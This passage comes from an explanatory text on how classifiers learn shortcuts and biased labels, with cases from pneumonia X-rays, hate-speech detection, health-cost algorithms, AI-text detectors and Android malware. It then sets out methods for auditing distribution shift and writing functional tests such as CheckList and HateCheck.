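Combining data from several places seems a sensible way to make it more representative, but it can create a shortcut of its own. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a network in Indiana. A neural network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images gave these results:

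| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The combined score is higher than the score for either hospital because the AUC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without, and many of these pairs mix the two hospitals. In the combined set, about 92% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. A rule that always ranks Mount Sinai images higher is therefore correct for roughly 73% of pairs. In another 25% or so, both images come from the same hospital, and guessing gets half of those right. Together these give an AUC of about 0.86 using only the hospital each image came from. Zech and colleagues tested such a rule, and its AUC was 0.861.

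The network could only use this shortcut if it could recognise the hospital from the image. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from both. One cue was the metal token that technicians place on a patient to mark left or right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. A network could also distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department every time, because they used machines from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so training and testing in a single hospital would not have removed the shortcut.

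To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
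| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal, the hospital gave no clue to the diagnosis, and the network did equally well on images from the training hospitals and from Indiana. Unequal rates raised its score at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut, since the experiment varied little besides the rates. Only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise and the differences within the last column could be due to chance. The gaps between the last two columns in the unequal sets are too large to be due to chance.

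Networks trained on a single hospital system did not do significantly worse in Indiana than in their own system (0.725 against 0.750 for NIH, and 0.756 against 0.802 for Mount Sinai), but Indiana had only 39 cases, so a moderate drop would be easy to miss. The labels also caused some of the difference in pneumonia rates, because at Mount Sinai a report that merely mentioned pneumonia as a possibility counted as positive.

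Later work found that a classifier's performance can differ even between datasets from the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two such sets of chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set that had supplied its training data and 0.67 on the other. The second set covered a period almost a year longer, so changes over time may explain part of the drop.

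Testing at another hospital won't reveal every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a classifier may learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Since hospitals everywhere use these tubes, the classifier could score well at a new site while still missing the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

### Labels that reflect the annotators

In 2019, Google's Perspective tool gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%. The second sentence harmlessly says the same thing in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) uses this example to explain how labels can go wrong. Annotators who don't know the dialect mark harmless tweets as offensive, and the classifier learns to associate features of the dialect with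 the offensive label. The held-out labels contain the same mistake, so held-out accuracy can't expose it.

Sap and colleagues estimated the dialect of each tweet from its words and trained a classifier on a widely used collection of about 25,000 tweets. Even if the annotators' labels are taken as correct, the classifier wrongly labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Its accuracy was nevertheless higher on African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%. This is possible because the annotators had labelled most tweets in that dialect offensive, so a classifier that labels nearly all of them offensive would match most of the annotators' labels.

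The pattern also appeared in a set of 56 million tweets from outside the collection, where the classifier was more than twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Sap and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that tweets in different dialects are equally toxic on average.

The collection had also started from a search for terms in a hate speech database, so keyword sampling could have produced some of the association between dialect and label. In a separate experiment that isolated the annotators' influence, Sap and colleagues had three groups of people relabel 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third considered the author's likely race. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone was 0.55 in the group that saw only the tweet and 0.44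 in each of the others.

The tweets were the same, so the ratings must have depended partly on what annotators knew about the author. It's less clear which ratings were better. About 75% of the annotators were white, and some may have chosen milder labels so as not to seem prejudiced. The experiment doesn't show how many of the original labels were wrong.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of Twitter data and found the difference between dialects in all of them. Razo and Kübler point out that the difference remained when Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same keyword.

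### A label that stands in for something else

Sometimes every label is accurate but records the wrong thing. US hospitals and insurers use software to pick out patients with complex needs for extra care. Need is hard to look up in a database, and sicker people tend to cost more, so the designers of one widely used program trained it to predict what each patient would cost. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that, because access to care is unequal, less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so equal costs do not mean equal need.

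Suppose two patients have the same four chronic illnesses. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $10,000 a year. The other has trouble getting appointments, and her care costs $6,000. A program that ranks need by predicted cost will rank the second patient as less in need of help, even if it predicts both costs perfectly. It will also get a perfect score on the held-out set, because the labels there are costs too. Testing it at another hospital would not reveal the error if the testers again compared its predictions with costs.

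Obermeyer and colleagues could see the error because they had a separate measure of health. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm gives each patient a risk score. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, patients above the 97th percentile entered the care programme automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctor for a decision. *Research Insights*, a summary of the study by the health policy foundation NIHCM, reports that Black patients at the automatic cutoff had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

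Removing this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. According to NIHCM, the bias fell by 84% when the researchers changed the model to also predict the number of chronic illnesses. This large reduction suggests that the choice of label caused most of the problem.

### What text detectors rely on

Most of these studies are from 2017 to 2019, but shortcuts still cause errors in current classifiers, such as detectors of machine-written text. Newer text generators cause some of these detectors' failures, but detectors also fail when only the subject, the prompt or the collection changes.

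*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) trained four kinds of classifier on 30 measurable features, such as punctuation and sentence length, using two collections made for competitions in 2025, PAN and COLING. The human texts in PAN were largely fiction, while COLING drew on Wikipedia, Reddit, scientific papers and how-to guides. Detectors trained on PAN had F1 scores of 95.5 to 97.3 on held-out PAN texts but only 67.2 to 76.6 on COLING texts. Detectors trained on COLING scored 75.5 to 80.3 on held-out COLING texts and did slightly better on PAN. They may have learned more general cues from the more varied collection, or PAN may be easier to classify.

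The study then used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features behind it. In PAN, the most important feature was the variety of parts of speech. In COLING, it was the number of paragraphs, followed by how far a compression program could shrink the text. The machine texts that the COLING detector caught had a median of one paragraph, as did the human texts it wrongly flagged. The human texts it correctly recognised had a median of 17. The detector had apparently learned to treat a single paragraph as a sign of machine writing, but the number of paragraphs reflected how the collection was formatted and is weak evidence of who wrote a text.

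This detector flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%) as machine-written and missed only 139 of 6,280 machine texts. These counts give an F1 of 0.81, which on its own gives little indication of how often the detector mislabels human texts.

The PAN detectors' collapse on COLING may be partly due to a difference in how one feature, the variety of parts of speech, was calculated. Its published average is about 2 in PAN and 12 in COLING. The study defines the feature as a Shannon entropy, which could not exceed 5.6 bits even with 50 equally common parts of speech. If the calculation differed between the collections, the feature the PAN detectors relied on most would have been meaningless on COLING.

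*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (Xia, Stańczak and Roth, 2026) provides cleaner evidence because the researchers changed one thing at a time. They took 3,000 human texts from each of four sources: scientific abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions. They then had seven language models generate a counterpart to every text with each of six prompting methods. They removed giveaways such as "Certainly!" and bullet points, and trained a separate detector for each combination of source, language model and prompting method.

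Detectors were nearly perfectly accurate when the training and test texts came from the same prompt, model and source. Accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% when either the training or the test texts came from a prompt containing three human-written examples. Detectors trained on text by the Qwen or Solar models did poorly on text by Llama. Accuracy fell most when the source changed. Detectors trained on abstracts scored as low as 57% on news, where guessing would give about 50%.

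To look for the cause, Xia and colleagues measured how much the difference between human and machine text in each of 80 linguistic features changed from the training to the test data. When the language model changed, these shifts correlated moderately with accuracy, with correlations of 0.42 for past-tense verbs with one type of detector and 0.39 for the pronoun "it" with the other. The largest drop in accuracy came when the source changed, and it is the least well explained. Passive verbs, which are common in abstracts, had a correlation of about 0.3, but no feature remained significant after correcting for the number tested. Correlations also can't prove that a detector used a feature. Proving that would require pairs of texts that differ only in that feature.

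### Whether large pretrained models solve the problem

Most of the classifiers above were small and had little information beyond their training collection. A model pretrained on a large part of the internet should depend less on chance patterns in one collection, because its training data includes "football" and "gay" in millions of harmless sentences.

Pretraining alone does not prevent these errors. Xia and colleagues built their detectors by fine-tuning two pretrained models, XLM-RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and the detectors still dropped to 57%. A model fine-tuned on a narrow collection tends to learn whatever separates the labels in that collection. However, both models are much smaller than the language models of 2026, and Xia and colleagues caution that generative models may behave differently.

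The best evidence for the objection comes from models without this training, such as the 2026 language models that rarely flagged human texts in the tests by Yuan and colleagues. A model that never trains on a collection can't learn that collection's shortcuts. Broad training data also helps. The LLMTrace detector for whole texts performed almost as well when its training data excluded one developer's models. However, that test changed the generator but not the subject or the source of the human texts.

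Combining simple classifiers can make them much less fragile. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, the best single classifier trained on PAN had an average F1 of 64.0 on a third collection, while a combination of four classifiers reached 94.6. Part of the weakness therefore lay in the individual classifier rather than the data.

Using a larger model does not correct faulty labels. A larger model trained on health costs will predict costs more accurately but still underestimate the needs of patients who have poor access to care. One trained on the tweet labels will reproduce the annotators' judgements more faithfully, including the mistaken ones. Developers can avoid those labels by describing the task to a language model, but how that model classifies offensive language also depends on text and ratings that people produced. Developers would still need to check its answers on African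 American English against the judgement of people who speak the dialect.

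## Auditing the data and testing on later or different sources

Testers can find many likely errors before running any tests by comparing a classifier's training data with the inputs it receives now. Suppose that in 2026 the website from the earlier example audits its abuse filter this way to list the kinds of posts on which the filter probably fails.

### Recording where the examples came from

The website starts by writing down when, where and how it collected the training posts, who labelled them and under which rules. It finds that all 20,000 posts come from its discussion forum and date from 2019. Staff found half of them by searching for known insults and sampled the rest at random. Five temporary workers labelled the posts under a rule the website has since tightened, and nobody recorded which dialects they knew.

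Details like these can change results a great deal. Much of the evidence comes from research on malware (malicious software), because public archives hold millions of dated Android apps. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the TESSERACT*, compared two collections of apps from 2014 to 2018. Both followed the usual rules for a fair test, but five different malware detectors all scored higher on one than on the other. The collections were similar in size and differed in three other ways:

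- One dated each app by its first submission to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus programs. The other used a date stored in the app's code, which attackers can change. Old malware also resurfaces years later, so even a correct creation date may not show when users encountered it.
- One counted an app as malware only if 15 antivirus programs flagged it, while the other required four. Both left out apps with fewer flags, which removes doubtful cases and can make the test easier.
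- One took nearly all its harmless apps from Google Play and most of its malware from a separate malware archive. The other took both from the same group of app markets.

The source of the labels also matters. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used experts' technical reports to label 8,172 malicious apps by family, a group of related malware. Classifiers trained on these labels identified the family with more than 96% accuracy. When the training labels came from antivirus programs instead, accuracy against the experts' labels was only about 60%, though part of the drop probably comes from different names for the same family. Two automatic labelling tools agreed with each other but contradicted the experts on about a quarter of the apps that both tools had labelled, so agreement between labellers is weak evidence that a label is right.

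The website should also remove duplicates, because a copied post can land in both the training data and the held-out set. *Better Call Graphs* (Hossain, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found many copies of the same app under different names in existing malware collections.

### Comparing old inputs with current ones

The next step needs a sample of current posts but no new labels. The simplest comparison counts how many posts contain each word. If the website takes 10,000 posts from each year, it can rank words by

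(number of 2026 posts with the word + 1) / (number of 2019 posts with the word + 1)

Adding 1 avoids division by zero for words that nobody used in 2019. A word in 10 old posts and 200 new ones gets 201/11, or about 18. Somebody then has to read some of the posts, because the ratio doesn't distinguish a new insult from a word that came from the news, such as "corona", which the pandemic brought into the German newspaper comments.

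A cue can also lose its value without becoming rarer. Hossain and colleagues give the example of apps that send details of a phone's SIM card over the network. This was once a good sign of malware, but harmless apps now do it for two-factor authentication.

Label frequencies come next. The website has no labels for the 2026 posts, but it can compare the labels that the filter itself assigns. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, use a chi-squared test for this:

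X² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

Suppose the filter flags 65 of 1,000 posts from 2019 and 90 of 1,000 from 2026. If the rate had not changed, we would expect 77.5 flagged and 922.5 unflagged posts in each year, which gives X² = 4.37. With two labels, chance produces a value above 3.84 only one time in 20, so the rate has probably changed. A steady rate would not show that the filter still works, because the share of flagged posts also stays the same if abuse becomes more common and the filter misses all the additional abuse.

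### A classifier that tells old from new

Counting single words misses differences in style, length or combinations of words. A second classifier, trained to tell old posts from new ones, can find these too. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure in five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of old and current posts and label them "old" and "new".
2. Shuffle them and divide them at random into a training part and a test part.
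3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict "old" or "new".
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% that guessing would give.

If the two samples come from the same distribution, the accuracy on n test posts varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. For 1,000 test posts that is 1.6 percentage points, so accuracy exceeds 52.6% by chance less than one time in 20. For 10,000 test posts the threshold is 50.8%. A score near 50% means only that this classifier found no difference, and another one might. A classifier trained on few examples is likely to miss a real difference. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments on images, the method detected 21% of simulated shifts with 100 new images and 67% with 10,000.

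The overall score can also hide the most important finding. Suppose 2% of the new posts contain a word that no old post contains, and the samples are otherwise alike. The best possible classifier labels those posts "new" and everything else "old". It is right about all the old posts and 2% of the new ones, so its accuracy is 51%. The website would need about 6,800 test posts to have even a 50% chance of distinguishing that accuracy from guessing.

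Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest checking which features the second classifier relies on most and which examples it labels most confidently. Here, the new word would have a large weight even though the accuracy is close to 50%. The posts that the classifier most confidently labels "new" are a good place to start reading, and the same confidence score can later be used to find unusual posts in live traffic.

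The second classifier never sees whether a post is abusive, so it can detect covariate shift but may miss pure concept drift.

### Why a detectable difference may be harmless

A high score shows that old and new posts differ, but the difference may have nothing to do with abuse. If the forum doubled its length limit in 2022, the second classifier could tell old posts from new ones by length alone, while the filter remained as accurate as before.

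Rabanser and colleagues found two clear cases in which training and test data differed detectably but harmlessly. In the first, they trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one half of a full rotation, then gave it views from the other half. Their statistical tests easily detected the difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not suffer. The second was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test sets are supposed to be alike. The difference between the two sets is statistically unmistakable, and it is visible in the sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set and are more open in the test set.

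Rabanser and colleagues suggest checking whether a difference does harm by labelling the inputs that the second classifier most confidently classifies as new and measuring the original classifier's accuracy on them. In their experiments, labelling between 0.1% and 1% of the sample gave a good estimate. Most of the shifts were artificial changes to small images, though, so text may require labelling a larger share. The website should also label a random sample of current posts, because a familiar-looking sentence with a new meaning would not rank as new.

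Newer research tries to detect harmful shifts without labels for the new inputs. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for models that classify rows of a table. The method briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on the new inputs while staying correct on a few labelled old ones. This is easier when the new inputs are unlike the old, so an unusually low error on the old ones raises an alarm. On 14 datasets, the method matched or beat 15 others at detecting harmful shifts and was much less prone to false alarms about harmless ones. But its mathematical guarantee of detection covers only extreme shifts, and the required condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets for which the researchers estimated it.

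Some differences come from faults in the software that prepares the data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fault and a real change in the population can look the same in the data. The paper's method is to reproduce the observed change in older labelled data and measure the effect on the model. For example, if the website's new app strips accents from letters, the website can strip them from its labelled 2019 posts and run the filter again. Any drop in accuracy then comes from the missing accents, because nothing else has changed.

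### Splitting the data by date

Once the website has labelled some recent posts, it can measure the decline directly. A time-ordered split, in which every training example is older than every test example, imitates deployment.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) showed in *TESSERACT* how much a detector's measured performance depends on how the data are split into training and test sets. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and tested two published detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid. The table gives the F1 for malware under four different splits.

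| Division of the data | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random parts, each used once for testing | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of close variants. A random split usually puts at least one member of every family into the training data, whereas a detector in use must keep classifying apps from families that didn't exist when it was trained. This probably explains most of the gap between the first and last rows. The training data for the random split also included apps from all three years, while the time-ordered split used a single year, so part of the gap may come from having less training data.

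Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a sound evaluation:

1. All training examples are older than all test examples.
2. Within each test period, the malware and the harmless apps come from the same stretch of time. Otherwise a detector can score well by recognising the age of an app, for instance from newer system functions that it calls.
3. The share of malware in the test set is close to the share in actual use, which they estimated at 10% for Android apps.

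Breaking the last condition can make a poor detector look excellent. A version of MaMaDroid trained on 90% malware had an F1 of 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.96 when 90% were. A program that flagged every app would get 0.95 on the second test. The same conditions apply to comments. If the website took its abusive posts from a 2026 archive of user complaints and its harmless ones from 2019, a classifier could learn to recognise the year instead of the abuse.

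### Summarising a decline in one number

A time-ordered test gives a separate score for each month or year. Pendlebury and colleagues summarise these scores as the area under time, or AUT. For a score f measured in N successive periods,

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)] / 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

where f(xₖ) is the score in period k. The formula averages each pair of neighbouring scores and then takes the mean of those averages. This is the trapezoidal rule for the area under a curve, scaled so that a perfect classifier gets 1. If the abuse filter scores 0.90, 0.84, 0.78 and 0.60 in four successive periods, the pairs average 0.87, 0.81 and 0.69, and

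AUT = (0.87 + 0.81 + 0.69) / 3 = 0.79

An ordinary mean would be 0.78. The AUT is slightly higher because the first and last periods count half as much as the others, which reduces the effect of the final drop. A filter that scored 0.79 in every period would have the same AUT but would be much better today. Reports should therefore show the separate scores next to the AUT.

The measure can still change which classifier looks best. Over 24 months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.58, and a neural network using the same features had 0.64. The two had performed about equally well on random splits, and Drebin was ahead for the first few months.

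Later studies found declines of very different sizes. An extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) covered 259,230 Android apps over five years and added malicious Windows programs and PDF files, for which the decline was smaller. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on Android apps from 2021 and tested it on apps from the next two years. Without updates, the detector's AUT was 0.61, so the problem persisted in newer apps.

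Karbab (2026), in *AsmRAG*, measured the decline for Windows malware, using training files from before June 2022 and test files from June 2023 to December 2024, split by date into four equal groups. EMBER, a detector based on general file statistics, had F1 scores of 0.948, 0.936, 0.922 and 0.905 on the four groups, from earliest to latest, which gives an AUT of 0.928. A detector that treats files as images lost 3.4 points from the first group to the last. Karbab's own system, which compares pieces of code with known malware, lost 1.7 points.

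These losses are small, but the test was probably easier than real use. All 17 malware families in the test set also appear in the training data, so the detectors were never tested on a new family. Nearly every family also has almost exactly a fifth of its files in the test set, which is hard to explain if the files were split by date alone.

Pretrained models make it harder to ensure that training data is older than test data. *Moirae* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that identifies Android malware without training on labelled apps. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while a detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 fell from 92.46% to 61.50%. However, the system's underlying models may have learned about some of this malware from material published after 2021. To rule that out, testers would need apps newer than the models.

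### Results depend on the dates chosen

A classifier's performance may not decline steadily as its training data ages. *Agent or Human?* (2026) trained a detector on software changes from June 2025 to recognise those written by the AI coding agent Copilot. Without updates, the detector's AUC fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then rose to 0.78 in August. Testing it only in May or only in August would have given a misleading picture of how its performance changed over time.

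The date of the split matters too. Chow and colleagues trained detectors on one year of apps and tested them on the next, for four pairs of years from the same collection. The table shows the AUT for three of them. DeepDrebin is the neural network that uses Drebin's features, and MalScan analyses how the functions in an app call one another.

| Training year → test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin | MalScan |
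|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 → 2015 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 2015 → 2016 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 2016 → 2017 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 2017 → 2018 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Mean | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Standard deviation | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

A researcher who happened to use only the last pair would conclude that MalScan is the best of the three, although it was clearly the worst in the other years. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck". They address it by moving the split through the whole collection and reporting the mean and standard deviation of the AUT. The results show that MalScan is weak on average and unreliable. They don't show whether Drebin or DeepDrebin is better, because a difference of 0.02 over four splits is too small.

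### Splitting the data by source

A split by source trains a classifier on examples from one place and tests it on another, as Zech and colleagues did with hospitals. Chow and colleagues did the same with app markets. These are the F1 scores for Drebin:

| Training apps | Tested on Google Play | Tested on other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 0.776 | 0.265 |
| Other markets | 0.415 | 0.658 |
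| Both equally | 0.740 | 0.659 |

A detector trained on one market did badly on the others. Training on both Google Play and other markets lowered the score by only 0.036 on Google Play and raised it by 0.659 elsewhere, so mixing the training data seems worthwhile here. But a single score on a mixed test set would have hidden how the detector did in each market, so Chow and colleagues recommend reporting every market separately.

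They also built a collection with harmless apps from one group of markets and malware from the other. Drebin's F1 was 0.899 when the test set had the same arrangement but 0.082 when it was reversed, because the detector had mostly learned to recognise the market. The website would create the same shortcut if it took all its harmless posts from the forum and all its abusive ones from comments under videos.

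Combining the two kinds of split helps show why the filter fails. If it does badly on forum posts from 2026, something has changed since 2019. If it does badly on video comments from 2019, the forum was the wrong source from the start. The website may need to label some old video comments to make this comparison.

### From falling scores to suspected gaps

All these splits need recent examples with reliable dates and labels, which are often scarce. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that research on drift in malware requires many samples over a long period with trustworthy timestamps. Even then, the newest labels may be the least reliable, because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, according to a finding cited by Pendlebury and colleagues. Labelling by hand is slow. McFadden and colleagues cite estimates that Google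 Play receives up to 10,000 apps a day, while an average company can examine about 80.

The splits also don't show which inputs cause the score to fall. Separate scores for different groups of inputs would help, but someone has to think of the groups first.

The audit suggests which groups to examine. The website's list might look like this, though each entry is still only a suspicion:

| Finding of the audit | Suspected error |
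|---|---|
| A once harmless word is about 18 times as common as in 2019, often as an insult | The filter misses abuse that relies on this word |
| Words for events after 2019, such as "lockdown", have large weights in the old-against-new classifier | It misses abuse that refers to these events |
| Members of a minority now use a former slur for themselves | It flags their harmless posts |
| Staff found half the training posts by searching for known insults | It misses abuse without such words and flags harmless posts that quote them |
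| Nobody recorded which dialects the annotators knew | It flags harmless posts in African American English |
| The website tightened its house rule after 2019 | It lets through posts that only the new rule forbids |
| All training posts come from the forum, but many current ones are short comments under videos | It makes more mistakes of both kinds on short comments |

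## Turning suspected gaps into written tests

The audit produced a list of suspected gaps in the website's abuse filter. The first was that the filter misses abuse that relies on a once harmless word. Suppose "kettle" has become an insult for older people who lose their temper over everything. The website's testers could wait for enough posts with the insult to appear and then label them, or they could write the posts themselves. Each written post, together with the label the testers consider correct, is a test case. A functional test is a set of test cases that all check one named behaviour, and its failure rate is the share of valid cases that the filter gets wrong.

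### From a suspicion to a functional test

"The filter misses the new insult" is too vague to test, because posts containing the word "kettle" don't all deserve the same label. Some call a person a kettle, some are about appliances, and some object to the insult. Each kind needs its own functional test. A name such as "flags comments that call a person a kettle" makes clear which posts belong in the test and what the right label is.

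The testers should decide on the expected label before they run the filter, since its output might otherwise influence them. The website's rules forbid insults, so the expected label for "My neighbour is a kettle" is "abusive". "What a kettle!" could be an insult or a happy customer's review, so the testers should either add enough context to decide or leave the sentence out.

The abusive examples should contain no older abuse. The filter catches 40% of the real posts with the new insult only because those posts also contain older abuse, and it might catch "My neighbour is a stupid kettle" because of the word "stupid". It will probably miss nearly every example without such words, so the failure rate of a functional test is a poor estimate of the error rate on the website.

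A missed sentence can have several explanations. The filter may not know the insult, or it may have trouble with short sentences. Changing one feature at a time helps to separate these:

| Test case | Expected label | Filter's answer |
|---|---|---|
| My neighbour is a kettle. | abusive | harmless |
| My neighbour is an idiot. | abusive | abusive |
| My neighbour has a kettle. | harmless | harmless |

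If the filter gives these answers, it catches an older insult in the same position, so neither the length nor the construction is the problem.

The first and last sentences form a contrast pair, two nearly identical inputs with different correct labels. The old filter lets both through and gets one right. If the website tried to fix it by flagging every post that contains "kettle", it would again get one right. Both versions score 50% on the individual sentences, but 0% if a pair counts as correct only when both answers are right. The pair score is fairer because neither version can tell the senses of "kettle" apart.

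Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) scored models in this stricter way in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They edited held-out examples from ten language datasets by hand, usually so that the correct label changed, and models did up to 25% worse on the edited versions. For many of the datasets, about a week of one person's work produced around 1,000 examples.

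Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's answers while writing test examples, because the examples then tend to target that model's particular weaknesses. This matters for the website because it will want to compare the old filter with a repaired one, and a suite made of the old filter's known mistakes would bias the comparison towards the new filter.

### The three test types of CheckList

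Software engineers have long tested programs by checking their output on chosen inputs, without looking at the code. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this to language models with a method called CheckList. Testers go through a list of abilities, such as vocabulary, negation and the handling of names, and consider three types of test for each:

- **Minimum functionality tests** are sets of simple inputs with known labels. All three sentences about the neighbour belong here.
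- **Invariance tests** change an input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another.
- **Directional expectation tests** change an input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction. Adding an insult to a comment, for example, should not make it look less abusive.

The last two types compare a model's predictions before and after a change to the text, so they work on real posts that nobody has labelled. A suite also needs cases with expected labels, because a filter that classifies every post as harmless passes every invariance test.

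A small suite for "kettle" could look like this:

| Behaviour | Type | Example | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the new insult | Minimum functionality | My neighbour is a kettle. | abusive |
| Allows the old sense | Minimum functionality | My neighbour has a kettle. | harmless |
| Flags an older insult (control) | Minimum functionality | My neighbour is an idiot. | abusive |
| Allows objections to the insult | Minimum functionality | Please don't call my neighbour a kettle. | harmless |
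| Allows people to use it of themselves | Minimum functionality | I'm 74 and proud to be a kettle. | harmless |
| Ignores who the target is | Invariance | "My neighbour is a kettle" becomes "My dentist is a kettle" | same answer |
| Ignores which appliance it is | Invariance | "My neighbour has a kettle" becomes "My neighbour has a toaster" | same answer |
| Reacts to an added insult | Directional expectation | "I disagree about the bus lane" gains "You kettle." | abuse score does not fall |

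Each behaviour needs several examples, because a filter may handle one wording and fail on another. Templates can generate these examples. With ten people and four ways of saying "is", the template "{PERSON} {IS} a kettle" gives 40 cases. These cases are very similar, so several templates with different sentence structures are better than one with a longer list of names.

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on commercial programs that classify text as positive, neutral or negative, and on two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on film reviews. The table gives some of the failure rates as percentages.

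| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated complaint ("The food is not poor") | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Complaint negated only at the end ("... but it wasn't") | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Invariance: another place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Invariance: another neutral word | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Direction: added negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

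BERT's trouble with negation was hard to see in its results on the held-out reviews. About 18% of them contained a negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of those correctly. Most of these reviews probably included other clues to the reviewer's opinion, whereas in the test cases the negation was the only clue.

To find out whether the method helps testers, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people two hours to test a model that recognises duplicate questions. Six worked unaided, six received the list of abilities, and six received the list and the template tools. The unaided testers wrote an average of 5.8 tests and found 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. Those with only the list averaged 10.2 tests and 5.5 bugs. Those who also had templates produced 198 cases per test instead of 5, but their average of 6.2 bugs was only slightly higher, and with groups this small the difference could easily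 be chance. Most of the benefit apparently came from knowing what to test, which testers can also learn from the website's audit.

### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) built *HATECHECK*, a full suite of tests for classifiers of hate speech, which they define as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. To decide what to test, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. Most interviewees had no technical background but had plenty of experience with moderation systems. Their most frequent complaint was that these systems remove counter speech, in which people quote or describe hate to object to it.

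The interviews and the literature produced 59 candidate behaviours. Röttger and colleagues dropped those that involve images, other languages or the surrounding conversation, and those with no broad agreement about the correct label, such as hateful jokes. They wrote a functional test for each of the remaining 29. Eighteen tests cover ways of expressing hate, including threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other 11 cover harmless text that resembles hate, and every case in them is a minimal variation on a hateful one. For example, "I love immigrants" is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants".

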